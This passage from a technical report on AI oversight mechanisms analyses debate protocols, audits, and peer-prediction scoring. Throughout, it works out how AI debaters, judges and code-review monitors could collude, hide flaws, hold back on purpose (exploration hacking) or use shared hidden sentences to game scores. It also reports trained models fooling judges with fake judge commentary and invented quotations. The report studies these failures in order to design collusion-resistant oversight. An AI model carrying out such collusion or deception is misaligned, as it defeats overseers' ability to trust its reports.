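However, Bob can also defeat some sound arguments. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims don't change the conclusion. An early version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

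Bob's guarantee is limited because it holds in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other then makes its best response. For any dishonest Alice, some Bob beats her on average, but which Bob does so depends on Alice, and the proof constructs him by playing Alice against herself repeatedly. The proof doesn't cover a Bob who would rather let her claim pass, because he isn't making a best response.

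Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. Irving explained in an online comment that the protocol requires Alice and Bob to be similar models, and that Bob must be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. Otherwise, Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. This requirement conflicts with the advice to use different model families, since similar models may make similar choices even without an agreement.

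### The instance-optimal protocol

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate does so only on average. It relies on a number called fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which measures how easily a few false subclaims can go unnoticed in an argument. In the earlier example, where Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support the claim, ρ is 4. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, one false report could overturn the majority, so ρ is 50 and Bob would have to check all 50 papers.

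The overseer sets a limit on ρ, and Alice loses at once if her argument's ρ exceeds it. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation as ρ. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. The two then repeat the process on that subclaim, and after d levels the judge checks the last one. One run therefore catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

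With ρ at 4 and three levels, each run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so it takes 191 runs to catch one with 95% probability. This is still far less work than checking everything, since an argument with 99 subclaims at each level has about 970,000 end points. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only for verdicts on individual questions.

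Whether Bob keeps his deal with Alice depends heavily on how the overseer pays him. When both play as they should, Bob gets nothing, because an honest Alice always wins. He also gets nothing if Alice lies and he deliberately picks true subclaims, so he loses nothing by taking the deal instead of playing honestly, but he may be tempted to break it. If the overseer pays for each run separately, breaking the deal earns Bob as little as 1/64 of the prize per run, or about 0.016 if the prize is 1. That is less than the 0.1 that hard work takes off his payoff in the effort example. If Bob instead wins the whole prize when any of the 191 runs exposes a lie, breaking the deal is worth about 0.95.

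The overseer may not need an AI in Bob's role. Bob solves a standard optimisation problem and makes a random choice, without ever having to decide whether a subclaim is true. Trusted software could do this when the rule for combining subclaims is as simple as a majority vote. Alice would then have no second debater to make a deal with, although someone would still have to check that her subclaims are relevant to the question.

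### Arguments that neither side tries

All these proofs concern each debater's best strategy, but training may not find it, because training reinforces only the strategies a model uses. Suppose a rebuttal would win 90% of debates, but a debater tries it only once in 100,000. There is then about a 10% chance that it appears at all in 10,000 training debates. If neither debater tries its strongest counterarguments, the reward cannot reinforce them.

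*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the term exploration hacking for a model that avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. The paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the company then resets the data centre.

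The argument has four steps: (1) debate training has brought both debaters close to their best play, (2) best play is honest on most questions, (3) continued training keeps the agent honest while it is in use, and (4) the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Exploration hacking threatens the first step, so the argument requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards.

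Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to get such evidence. A separate model could learn to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. The overseer could sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much better the best one does. Researchers could look inside the model for signs that some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on reward. They could also train models to hold back on purpose and test which methods overcome this.

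Another check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward falls, Bob has found winning arguments that the earlier training left unused. If it hardly changes, Buhl and colleagues count that as evidence against exploration hacking. The overseer could also freeze Bob and train Alice, to see whether she had been holding back. But if Bob avoided certain arguments in the first round of training, he may avoid them again in the second. Putting a different model in Bob's place would make the check more convincing.

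An overseer can't skip such checks and rely on the debaters' average rewards, because two debaters split the prize evenly whether both hold back or both try hard. Repeating the debate doesn't help much either. The sketch uses a finished paper only if it passes n separate debates. If each debate independently missed a false claim 20% of the time, five debates would all miss it only 0.03% of the time, but debaters with a deal would miss it in every debate.

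Marie Buhl, the sketch's first author, wrote online as Marie_DB that she was "definitely also worried" about debaters colluding to deceive the judge, and that the exploration guarantees are meant to address this. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw could get a higher reward in that debate by pointing it out. Evidence that further exploration would not significantly increase reward is therefore some evidence against collusion. She added that nobody yet knows whether any of the proposed methods will work, and the sketch calls this a major gap.

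Her reasoning is sound when the reward for each debate depends only on who wins it. It applies less well when debaters can return favours outside debate, because a debater can then give up reward in training and still gain overall.

A commenter on the online version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* objected that a complete solution would be almost as hard as aligning the AI. If a model knows a secret password that the overseer could verify, no realistic amount of random exploration will produce it. A full guarantee would therefore have to make the model reveal anything it knows that people can check. The commenter also doubted that an overseer could tell when the debaters were good enough, since more training would probably keep improving them, but thought that handling some cases at some levels of capability was very doable. To prevent deals between debaters, the overseer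 needs only the narrower guarantee that each debater points out the flaws it already knows about.

### Results from debate training

The best evidence on training comes from the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a solver and a critic compete for the votes of a weaker judge. They used mathematics problems with known answers, so they could measure accuracy without rewarding it. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own, and its weights stayed fixed. For comparison, they trained a solver with the same judge but no critic.

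Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, roughly nine in ten of its answers contained commentary made to look like it came from the judge or the critic. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

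That is a gain of only two percentage points, based on four training runs with debate, three without a critic and one on correct answers. The statistical comparison also treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. An overseer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate is much safer to use.

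The result also depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's answer. Letting the solver reply to the critique improved the weakened judge's verdicts but made no difference with the standard judge.

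Debate may not help much without training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that critics without further training help only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues didn't test for side contracts, but they used a single model for both roles, which should make it easy for the two sides to be lenient with each other. The critic did often concede early in training, but it rarely did so by the end. It attacked even when it was told to confirm correct solutions, because only attacks earned reward. Training on a constant-sum reward seems to have removed the leniency. This is weak evidence about other settings, because each debate was rewarded separately and neither side could return a favour in a later one.

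The researchers also ran an experiment similar to Buhl and colleagues' check. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could recognise errors but struggled to convince the judge of the truth. An overseer who sees a critic stop improving should consider this explanation before suspecting a deal.

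### Many ways to win

A debater can usually win with several arguments. It may be free to choose which true points to make, in what order and with what emphasis, and some choices may serve another aim of its own. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* models such a debater as picking the strategy that best serves its other aim while keeping its chance of winning above some level.

A constant-sum reward can't remove a debater's freedom to choose between arguments that are equally likely to win, because changing the size of the reward doesn't affect that choice. The opponent also gains nothing by objecting, because the winning argument is accurate enough to survive a challenge. The paper analyses one debater at a time, but the same freedom lets two debaters pursue a shared aim without reducing either one's chance of winning.

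The paper proposes a stricter check, which narrows the choice by looking for small deviations that persist over several rounds, even though each would pass on its own. This check takes more work from the judge and limits only the kind of strategy the paper studies. Buhl and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a research paper contains only true claims but frames them misleadingly. They suggest debating the agent's individual actions as well as the finished paper, but expect this to catch only some of the harm.

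### Deals with the judge

The debaters' payoffs add up to 1, but an AI judge's payoff isn't part of that sum. In an even contest, each debater expects 0.5. If the judge promises one of them the win, that debater gets 1 and the other gets 0. A judge whose reward doesn't depend on the verdict loses nothing by doing this, so the judge and the favoured debater jointly gain up to 0.5. In the effort example, the favoured debater could also stop working hard and save another 0.1.

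The overseer can fine the judge for wrong verdicts. Suppose the favoured debater is wrong, only the judge faces a fine, and an expert reviews 5% of verdicts. The debater can transfer at most 0.5 to the judge, so to offset this the fine must be at least 10 if transfers are lossless, or 5 if half their value is lost.

Keeping the judge's weights fixed, as Kenton and colleagues did, prevents it from learning to exchange verdicts for favours during training. But the judge may already favour certain outcomes, and debaters can more easily find and exploit its weaknesses if it doesn't change. Buhl and colleagues consider a judge that simulates human verdicts and warn that it might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They would rely on tests showing that the judge isn't capable of this, though they aren't sure such tests would work for highly capable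 judges.

In the online discussion, Marie_DB acknowledged that the sketch barely covers deals between debaters and judges. She hopes that a judge can be much less capable than the debaters, perhaps too weak for exploration hacking. But a weak judge may also make poor use of a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found this problem in weaker AI models but not in humans. This is a reason to use human judges for at least some debates, although they have biases that debaters can exploit.

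A judge that must follow a published rule has less discretion to offer in a side contract. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies judges that announce in advance how each pair of arguments will affect the debaters' chances of winning, which always add up to 1. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly raised or lowered productivity. One economist can point to 32 supporting cases and the other to 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each.

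Both economists can easily find four cases, so the politician can't tell from the cases who is right. One of Heckett and Conitzer's methods is to announce a random ranking of all possible submissions and let the higher-ranked submission win. The first economist can choose from 35,960 sets of four cases and the second from only 70. If both submit their highest-ranked set, the second wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If the politician had asked for one case each, the second's chance would have been 8 in 40, or 20%.

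The method needs evidence that the judge can verify, and it rewards the side with more evidence, even when the other side's evidence is better. It also doesn't prevent a deal between the economists, since the first could deliberately submit a low-ranked set. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even determining whether a perfect rule exists can be computationally very hard.

### Audits with fines for both debaters

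The debaters' remaining joint gains come from saving effort or from a shared interest in a wrong verdict. The overseer can offset both by auditing some verdicts and fining both debaters when a verdict turns out to be wrong. This deliberately breaks the constant sum, because each fine lowers the debaters' total payoff.

In the effort example, each debater gains 0.1 if both coast. Suppose coasting raises the chance of a wrong verdict by 0.4, for instance from 0.1 to 0.5. Coasting no longer pays if

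audit rate × 0.4 × fine ≥ 0.1

Each debater's fine has to be at least 5 if the overseer audits 5% of verdicts, but a fine of 1 is enough if it audits 25%.

The fines have to be larger if the debaters want a wrong verdict for its own sake. If each debater values a wrong verdict at 1, the same as winning the debate, coasting brings each a further 0.4 × 1, for a total gain of 0.5 each.

| Audit rate | Fine if coasting only saves effort | Fine if each debater also values a wrong verdict at 1 |
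|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 25 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 5 |

The last column applies when debaters benefit from a wrong verdict even if an audit later exposes it. If the overseer audits before acting on the verdict and corrects any error, the fine must be 24 in the 5% case and 4 in the 25% case.

Rare audits with heavy fines save expert time, and the overseer gives up nothing by deducting a fine from training reward. But in 1,000 debates, coasting leads to only about 20 extra fines at a 5% audit rate, compared with 100 at 25%, so the training signal is noisier. A deployed system with a limited budget may also be unable to pay a large fine.

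Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise a wrong verdict 75% of the time and mark a correct one as wrong 5% of the time. Coasting then raises the chance of a fine by 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.014, so at a 5% audit rate the fine has to rise from 5 to about 7. The debaters would also both benefit from reaching whichever verdict the auditor tends to prefer.

Fining both debaters for a wrong verdict punishes a debater that argued well for the truth and still lost. The overseer could instead double the fine and impose it only on the winner, which takes the same total from the pair. As with forfeited bonds, the money must not go to the other colluder.

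Audits work only on questions that an expert can settle, though the expert may need much more time than the judge had. If debaters can recognise those questions, they can work hard on them and make little effort on the rest. The overseer should therefore wait until after the debate to select verdicts at random for auditing, and should include some questions that look too hard to check but whose answers it already knows.

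### Cooperative debate

Some researchers think competition itself causes problems, so they reject constant-sum rewards. Their main argument is that a debater rewarded for winning will mislead the judge when doing so helps it win.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI consultants that disagree on a question try to resolve their disagreement. In each round, they look for the point that divides them, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they agree, the judge normally accepts the shared answer. Otherwise, the judge chooses between their two answers.

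The judge was right 62.1% of the time on average across three sets of expert-level questions, compared with 49.2% when each consultant had to defend its original answer. Jiang and colleagues focus on questions where one of the two answers is correct, so guessing would be right half the time, and ordinary debate did no better.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* tested collaborative debate on finding errors in AI-written answers. Methods were scored from 0 to 100, with most weight given to catching every error. Over ten repetitions with each of four pairs of models, collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. For the two pairs of similarly capable models, it also beat the better model working alone, by 2.6 and 2.1 points. When one model was much weaker than the other, this advantage shrank or disappeared.

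The competing debaters more often made up evidence and overstated their confidence. The paper offers a theoretical reason for their poor results. If debaters can make claims without penalty and the judge can't check them, there is always an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from the debate. The problem is less serious in protocols where the judge can verify the disputed point, because an honest debater can then prove its opponent wrong.

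These are substantial improvements, but the models were following instructions to cooperate and had not been trained on a cooperative reward, so neither experiment shows what models would learn from such a reward. The competing debaters hadn't trained for debate either, and each had to defend an assigned or initial position. Kenton and colleagues trained both sides and let the solver choose its answer. Given these differences, the results are compatible with theirs.

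Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat their cooperative method and debate about equally. That may be true of a single dishonest model, but two colluding models would find the cooperative method easier to defeat. They need only agree on the same wrong answer, an outcome Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and the judge will almost always accept it. In debate, each model has to defend a different answer, so the judge at least still sees the right one.

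The earlier post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposed rewards that aren't zero-sum, arguing that they would keep a dishonest debater from arguing forever. Its author no longer supports the proposal, and conceded after a discussion in the comments that the post gives little argument for preferring such rewards. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring rule.

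Cooperative debate is a reasonable choice when the overseer has good reason to trust the models and mainly wants better answers. An overseer that doesn't trust them could let two models work out an answer together and then reward a third for refuting it. The third model could collude with the other two, so the overseer would also need to audit the answers on which all three agree.

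## Scoring models against each other's reports

Audits need an expert who can settle whether a verdict was right. When no expert can, the overseer can still compare several AI systems' reports on the same thing. If two monitors have read the same program, one's findings are evidence of what the other found. The overseer can therefore reward each monitor according to how well its report predicts the other's. Researchers call this peer prediction or peer scoring.

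Bergemann and colleagues analyse peer scoring alongside two other mechanisms: coupled rewards, which depend on how far apart two models' actions are, and a reward menu, from which a weak monitor chooses how the overseer will reward a stronger model. For each mechanism, they prove that no system gains by departing from its role while the others keep to theirs. They don't ask what two systems could gain by pooling their payoffs, so the calculations of joint gains below are this report's own.

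### Bets on another monitor's report

The idea comes from auction theory. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied bidders who know things about each other that the seller doesn't. They worked out when the seller can use the bidders' knowledge to earn as much as if it knew the most every bidder would pay. d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, describe the technique as making agents bet on what the others will announce. An agent's private information changes what it expects the others to say, so its choice of bet reveals that information.

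Bergemann and colleagues give an abstract example with two agents, who can be read as monitors reviewing code. Half of all programs are sound, and neither monitor sees a flaw in them. The other half have a flaw that exactly one monitor sees. Each monitor reports "clean" or "flaw". The overseer wants both monitors to approve the program if both reports are clean, and both to reject it otherwise. But each monitor values approving a program at 1, whatever it has seen.

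A monitor that saw nothing wrong should believe with probability 2/3 that the other saw nothing either, while one that saw a flaw can be certain that the other saw none. Each report therefore implies probabilities for the other monitor's report. The score is twice the probability given to the other monitor's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. For example, "clean" implies a probability of 2/3 that the other monitor also reports "clean" and 1/3 that it doesn't, and the squares of these add up to 5/9. If the other monitor does report "clean", the score is 2 × 2/3 − 5/9 = 7/9. The overseer multiplies every score by a scale, L.

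| | Other reports "clean" | Other reports "flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports "clean"** | 7L/9 | L/9 |
| **Monitor reports "flaw"** | L | −L |

A monitor that saw no flaw gets 5L/9 on average for reporting "clean" and L/3 for reporting "flaw". A monitor that saw the flaw gets L for reporting it and 7L/9 for hiding it. Honest reporting is better by 2L/9 in both cases.

The overseer also has to offset the monitors' preference for approving programs. It deducts 1 from the reward of a monitor that approves when it should, and it penalizes disobedience heavily enough to deter it. The monitor's payoff then equals its score.

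The same method can enforce any rule the monitors can follow, provided that different private information always leads to different beliefs about the other monitor. The scale L has to be large enough to outweigh anything else a monitor might gain by lying. If a false report brought a monitor an extra 1, L would have to be at least 4.5, because the scoring gives an honest report an advantage of 2L/9.

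Bergemann and colleagues assume that the overseer can raise rewards without limit and at no cost, which is roughly true of training reward but not of a deployed system's budget. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) notes an earlier finding that the auction result fails if bidders dislike risk or can lose only a limited amount.

Peer scoring also can't separate two systems with the same beliefs but different aims, since both would place the same bet. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that the auction result depends on whether an agent's beliefs about the others determine its own preferences. A loyal monitor and a biased one trained on the same data might well expect the same reports from their peers.

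### What two monitors gain by hiding a flaw

If both monitors report honestly on a flawed program, their scores add up to L/9 + L = 10L/9. If the monitor that saw the flaw hides it, both report "clean" and their scores add up to 14L/9, a joint gain of 4L/9.

The monitor that saw nothing gains 6L/9 from the deal, while the one that hides the flaw loses 2L/9. If they make the deal after they know what they have seen, it therefore needs a transfer, and it can benefit both if k is above 1/3. If they agree in advance, they don't need a transfer, because always reporting "clean" brings each of them 7L/9 per program, compared with an average of 6L/9 for honesty.

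Raising the scale L strengthens each monitor's own incentive to be honest, but it raises the joint gain from hiding flaws in the same proportion. An L of 4.5, the smallest that offsets a private temptation of 1, gives the monitors a joint gain of 2 for every flaw they hide.

The deal does not enforce itself, because a monitor that expects the other to report "clean" does better by reporting "flaw", whether or not it saw one. If the two monitors work together repeatedly, the deal holds when

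δ ≥ (1 − 7/9)/(1 − 6/9) = 2/3

L cancels out of this condition, so a bigger scale does not make it harder for repetition to sustain a deal, unlike a bigger prize in debate.

A go-between could make a smaller deal hold even in a single meeting. Suppose a third model privately tells each monitor what to report, without regard to the program. With probability 2/3 it tells both to report "clean". Otherwise it picks one of them at random, with equal probability, to report "flaw" and tells the other to report "clean". If a monitor is told to report "clean", the probability that the other was told the same is 4/5, so its expected score is about 0.64L if it complies and 0.6L if it switches. A monitor told to report "flaw" gets L by complying, the highest score available. Neither gains by disobeying, and each averages about 0.70L instead of the 0.67L that honesty brings. Honest reporting is therefore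 not coalition-proof if the monitors can find such a go-between.

### A payment that depends only on the other's report

The overseer can remove the joint gain in this example by paying each monitor an extra 4L/9 whenever the other reports a flaw. A monitor can't change what the other reports, so the payment doesn't affect its own choice, and honesty is still better by 2L/9.

The payment changes the pair's total. One "clean" and one "flaw" now give the monitors 10L/9 + 4L/9 = 14L/9, the same as two reports of "clean". Two reports of "flaw" give them −2L + 8L/9 = −10L/9. Whatever the monitors have seen, honest reports give them the highest possible total, so G is zero. The go-between's plan also fails, because honest reporting now earns each monitor 7L/9 on average, and no other plan earns more.

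Under this repair, the pair neither gains nor loses by lying. But if each monitor values approval at 1.1 instead of the 1 that the overseer deducts, the pair gains 0.2 by hiding a flaw. A larger L would prevent either monitor from lying alone, but it wouldn't reduce this joint gain. The overseer needs some outside evidence to make honesty the better choice. For example, auditing 5% of approved programs and fining the pair more than 4 in total for a hidden flaw would outweigh the 0.2 on average.

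If all the reporters collude, a scoring rule can at best make honest reporting pay them as much as lying. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, point out that if all the reporters can coordinate and share their payments, they will choose whichever reports bring the most money, regardless of the truth. The overseer sees only those reports, so the best it can do is make the total payment the same for every combination that honest reporters might produce.

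### When the repair cannot be exact

The repair works because two honest monitors never both report a flaw, so the overseer can lower the total when both report one. If honest monitors could produce every combination of reports, the totals would all have to be equal. D'Aspremont and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that with two agents, keeping the totals equal in every case makes it impossible to give each agent a strict reason to be honest.

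To see why, suppose the first monitor ignores what it saw and picks its report at random, using the usual proportions of "clean" and "flaw". If honesty is strictly better for it, its expected payoff falls. The second monitor's expected payoff would also fall if it were the one picking at random. Both cases produce the same mix of report pairs, because the two reports are independent either way. Under that mix, each monitor's expected payoff is lower than when both are honest, so their expected total is lower too. The total therefore can't be the same for every pair of reports.

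A small departure from the example, such as both monitors occasionally seeing the same flaw, may not matter much. The original scores, with the extra payments, keep each monitor honest as long as a monitor that sees a flaw thinks the chance that the other saw it too is below 1/6. When both have seen it, the pair can still gain 24L/9 by having one report "clean". But the other still reports the flaw, so the program is still rejected and the overseer loses nothing.

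The problem is far worse for two monitors that usually see the same thing. Suppose each finds a flaw in half of all programs and they agree 80% of the time. Under the same scoring rule, each monitor gets 0.92L if their reports match and −0.28L if they differ. Each gets 0.72L more on average by reporting honestly than by lying. But when they have seen different things, matching their reports raises their combined score from −0.56L to 1.84L, a gain of 2.4L.

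The overseer can't close this gap with extra payments that depend only on the other model's report. Such payments add the same total to the two matching pairs of reports as to the two differing pairs, so matching pairs still bring 2.4L more on average, whatever the size of the payments.

This deal is also self-enforcing. If one monitor always reports "clean", the other gets 0.92L for doing the same and −0.28L for reporting a flaw. Both monitors prefer 0.92L to the 0.68L they would average by reporting honestly, so honest reporting is not coalition-proof, even without a go-between.

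Jurca and Faltings found the same weakness in schemes that compare each report with one other report. In their example, two customers of a plumber each get $2.62 if both give a bad rating, $1.54 if both give a good one, and nothing if their ratings differ. Telling the truth earns $1 more than lying if the other customer is truthful, and the average payment for it is about $1.40. If both customers always give a bad rating, each gets $2.62 every time.

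Their remedy when reporters can't share payments is to compare each report with at least three others and reward it for matching all but one of them. Reporters who all give the same report then miss the main reward. If reporters can share payments, one honest report from outside the group is enough, even when a single party controls all the others. The overseer pays the group according to how well its combined reports predict the outside one. The payments needed grow steeply once the group controls more than half of all reports. For AI monitors, the outside report could come from a human expert or a weaker model that the overseer trusts.

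Adding a third agent makes it possible to keep the total payment exactly constant, but doesn't prevent two agents from colluding. d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2003), in *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives*, proved that with at least three agents, a constant total is compatible with strict incentives for honesty for almost any pattern of beliefs. Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, reached a similar conclusion about a related condition. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) describes a simple method of picking two of the three agents at random, scoring them against each other and settling the difference with the third.

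Three monitors paid this way have nothing to gain as a group. But if two of them know they are the scored pair, they can still match their reports and take 2.4L from the third. An overseer concerned about pairs should therefore add up the payoffs within each pair as well as across the whole group.

### Peer prediction among language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on language models using a separate model, the expert, to supply the probabilities, so they didn't need to know in advance what each model believes about the others. The expert first estimates how likely one model's answer is, given only the question. It then estimates this again after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert read is scored by the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An informative answer should help the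 expert predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

In the training experiment, four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size. Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

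Judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times. Weak experts were often better than strong ones at exposing deception. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on the answer it has read. If that answer is misleading, the expert's prediction gets much worse and the score drops.

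The method has clear limits. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and whether answers were correct was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters, but −0.16 for one with 7 billion. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher average scores went with lower accuracy.

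The scoring rule prevents the simplest deal, in which every model always gives the same answer. An expert that has learned to expect that answer predicts it just as well without help, so no model scores anything. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models and experts start from the same beliefs, no other equilibrium gives any model more than honesty does.

The proof assumes that each model's answer depends only on what that model privately believes, so it doesn't cover two models that share a secret. Suppose both have the same list of 1,024 odd sentences and, for each question, both add the same one to their answers. The expert can't guess the sentence beforehand, but it can copy it from one answer when predicting the other. This could raise each model's score by up to 10 bits, even though the sentence carries no information about the question. The expert would have to notice the pattern,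 but Qiu and colleagues' prompt makes that easier by showing it both models' answers to three earlier questions.

Qiu and colleagues did not test such joint deviations. They say their theorems cover deception by one model at a time and that collusion needs further research. Their closest experiment varied how many of four models were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models generally scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

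The deceptive models in that experiment all had the same kind of instructions, but they could not agree on a shared lie or transfer part of their scores to each other. The experiment therefore shows how well the method works against many models lying separately. A pair trained on its combined score might find a strategy that is much harder to expose.

### Rewards that depend on disagreement

The earlier example of two models with opposite biases used coupled rewards. Each model chooses a number that should match a true value, and the rewards depend only on the gap between the two numbers. The overseer doesn't know the biases, but it knows how they are related.

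Suppose the second model's bias is always minus half the first's, for instance −0.2 when the first's is 0.4. Bergemann and colleagues' formula then penalises both models for the gap between their numbers, the first about twice as heavily because its bias is twice as large. A tuning parameter, η, sets the size of the penalties. At η = 0.1, the first model loses about 6.2 times the square of the gap, and the second loses about 2.8 times the square.

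The first model raises its number until the added penalty would exceed the added gain, and the second lowers its number in the same way. They settle 0.03 above the truth and 0.03 below it, where neither gains by moving alone. The gap of 0.06 is η times the difference between the biases, so in effect it reveals both biases and the penalties cancel them. As η approaches zero, both numbers approach the truth.

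As in the earlier example, the pair can still gain by moving both numbers together, which leaves the gap unchanged. With η close to zero, the models' total loss under honest play is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, the sum of their squared distances from their favourite numbers. If both choose a number 0.1 above the truth, each has a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.18. The pair gains 0.02, and the overseer's loss rises by the same amount.

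In the limit, the pair moves by the average of its biases, b₁ and b₂, and the joint gain and the overseer's loss both equal (b₁ + b₂)²/2. The deal is harmless only if the biases cancel. At η = 0.1 the pair gains slightly more, about 0.028, because it also saves on penalties by narrowing the gap.

The first model gains 0.07 from the shift and the second loses 0.05, so the deal requires a transfer and a k above about 0.71. It also requires enforcement or repeated interaction, because the only equilibrium is the honest one.

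To reduce the joint gain, the overseer needs some evidence of the true value. Suppose it finds the true value in a tenth of cases and fines each model 90 times its squared error. The expected fine is then 9 times the squared error. This cuts the pair's best shift from 0.1 to 0.01 and its gain from 0.02 to 0.002. As η approaches zero, these fines leave each model's own incentives intact, because honest models make almost no errors.

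### A menu of rewards for a weak monitor

In the third mechanism, a strong actor again chooses a number to match a true value, this time between 0 and 1. A weak monitor can't see the value, but it can see the actor's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor also has a bias, w, so its payoff is highest when the actor's number exceeds the true value by w. If the monitor could set the actor's rewards freely, it would set them so that the actor chose that number.

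The overseer therefore limits the monitor to a menu with one reward schedule for each bias the actor might have. For an actor with a bias of 0.3, the right schedule deducts 0.6 times the number chosen, which cancels the bias and leads the actor to choose the true value. A monitor with a positive w has an incentive to understate the actor's bias so that the actor overshoots the true value.

To prevent this, each schedule also makes two extreme numbers tempting to an actor whose bias the monitor has misreported. Suppose w is 0.1 and the monitor understates the actor's bias by 0.1. For most true values, the actor then overshoots by 0.1, as the monitor wants. But when the true value is above 0.9, the actor jumps to an extreme number, such as 1.6. On average, the monitor loses about 0.02 more than if it had been honest. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is always the monitor's best choice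 if the extremes are far enough out. The overseer only needs to know an upper limit on the size of w.

The monitor and the actor can still gain together after an honest report. Under the correct schedule, the actor does best by aiming for the true value, but the monitor does best if the actor's number is w higher. If the actor raises its number by w/2, it loses w²/4 and the monitor gains 3w²/4, for a joint gain of w²/2 (ignoring the edges of the range). With w at 0.1, the shift is 0.05 and the joint gain is 0.005. The deal is worthwhile if k is above 1/3.

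A pair that also coordinates the report can gain far more, because the menu pays the actor less when the monitor reports a larger bias. Suppose the actor has a bias of 0.3, the monitor has a bias of 0.1, and the menu includes a schedule for an unbiased actor. The monitor can choose that schedule, which saves the actor an average deduction of 0.3. The pair can then agree on a number 0.2 above the truth, halfway between the numbers they each prefer. Their joint gain is roughly 0.38, again ignoring the edges, and the overseer's loss rises from zero to about 0.04.

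The overseer can remove part of this gain by adding a fixed payment equal to the reported bias to each schedule. The payment offsets the average deduction and doesn't change what the actor or the monitor does alone. The pair still gains about 0.08 from the same deal, because the schedule for an unbiased actor doesn't discourage overshooting.

Bergemann and colleagues also consider a simpler arrangement, in which the monitor either lets the actor choose freely or imposes a default of 1/2. Even a monitor with no bias can gain from a deal. If the actor's bias is 0.5, the monitor would impose the default without a deal, and their combined loss would be about 0.42. If the monitor instead lets the actor choose in return for the actor's promise to overshoot by only 0.25, their combined loss falls to 0.125.

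That deal also lowers the overseer's average loss from about 0.083 to 0.063. If the actor's bias is 1, the actor overshoots by 0.5 under the same kind of deal, and the overseer's loss triples to 0.25. The deal hurts the overseer when the actor's bias exceeds about 0.58.

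## Making deals hard to strike

When two AI systems score each other, there can be a joint gain available to them that no change to the scores removes. To collect it, they must first agree on how to share it, which is difficult if each knows something the other doesn't.

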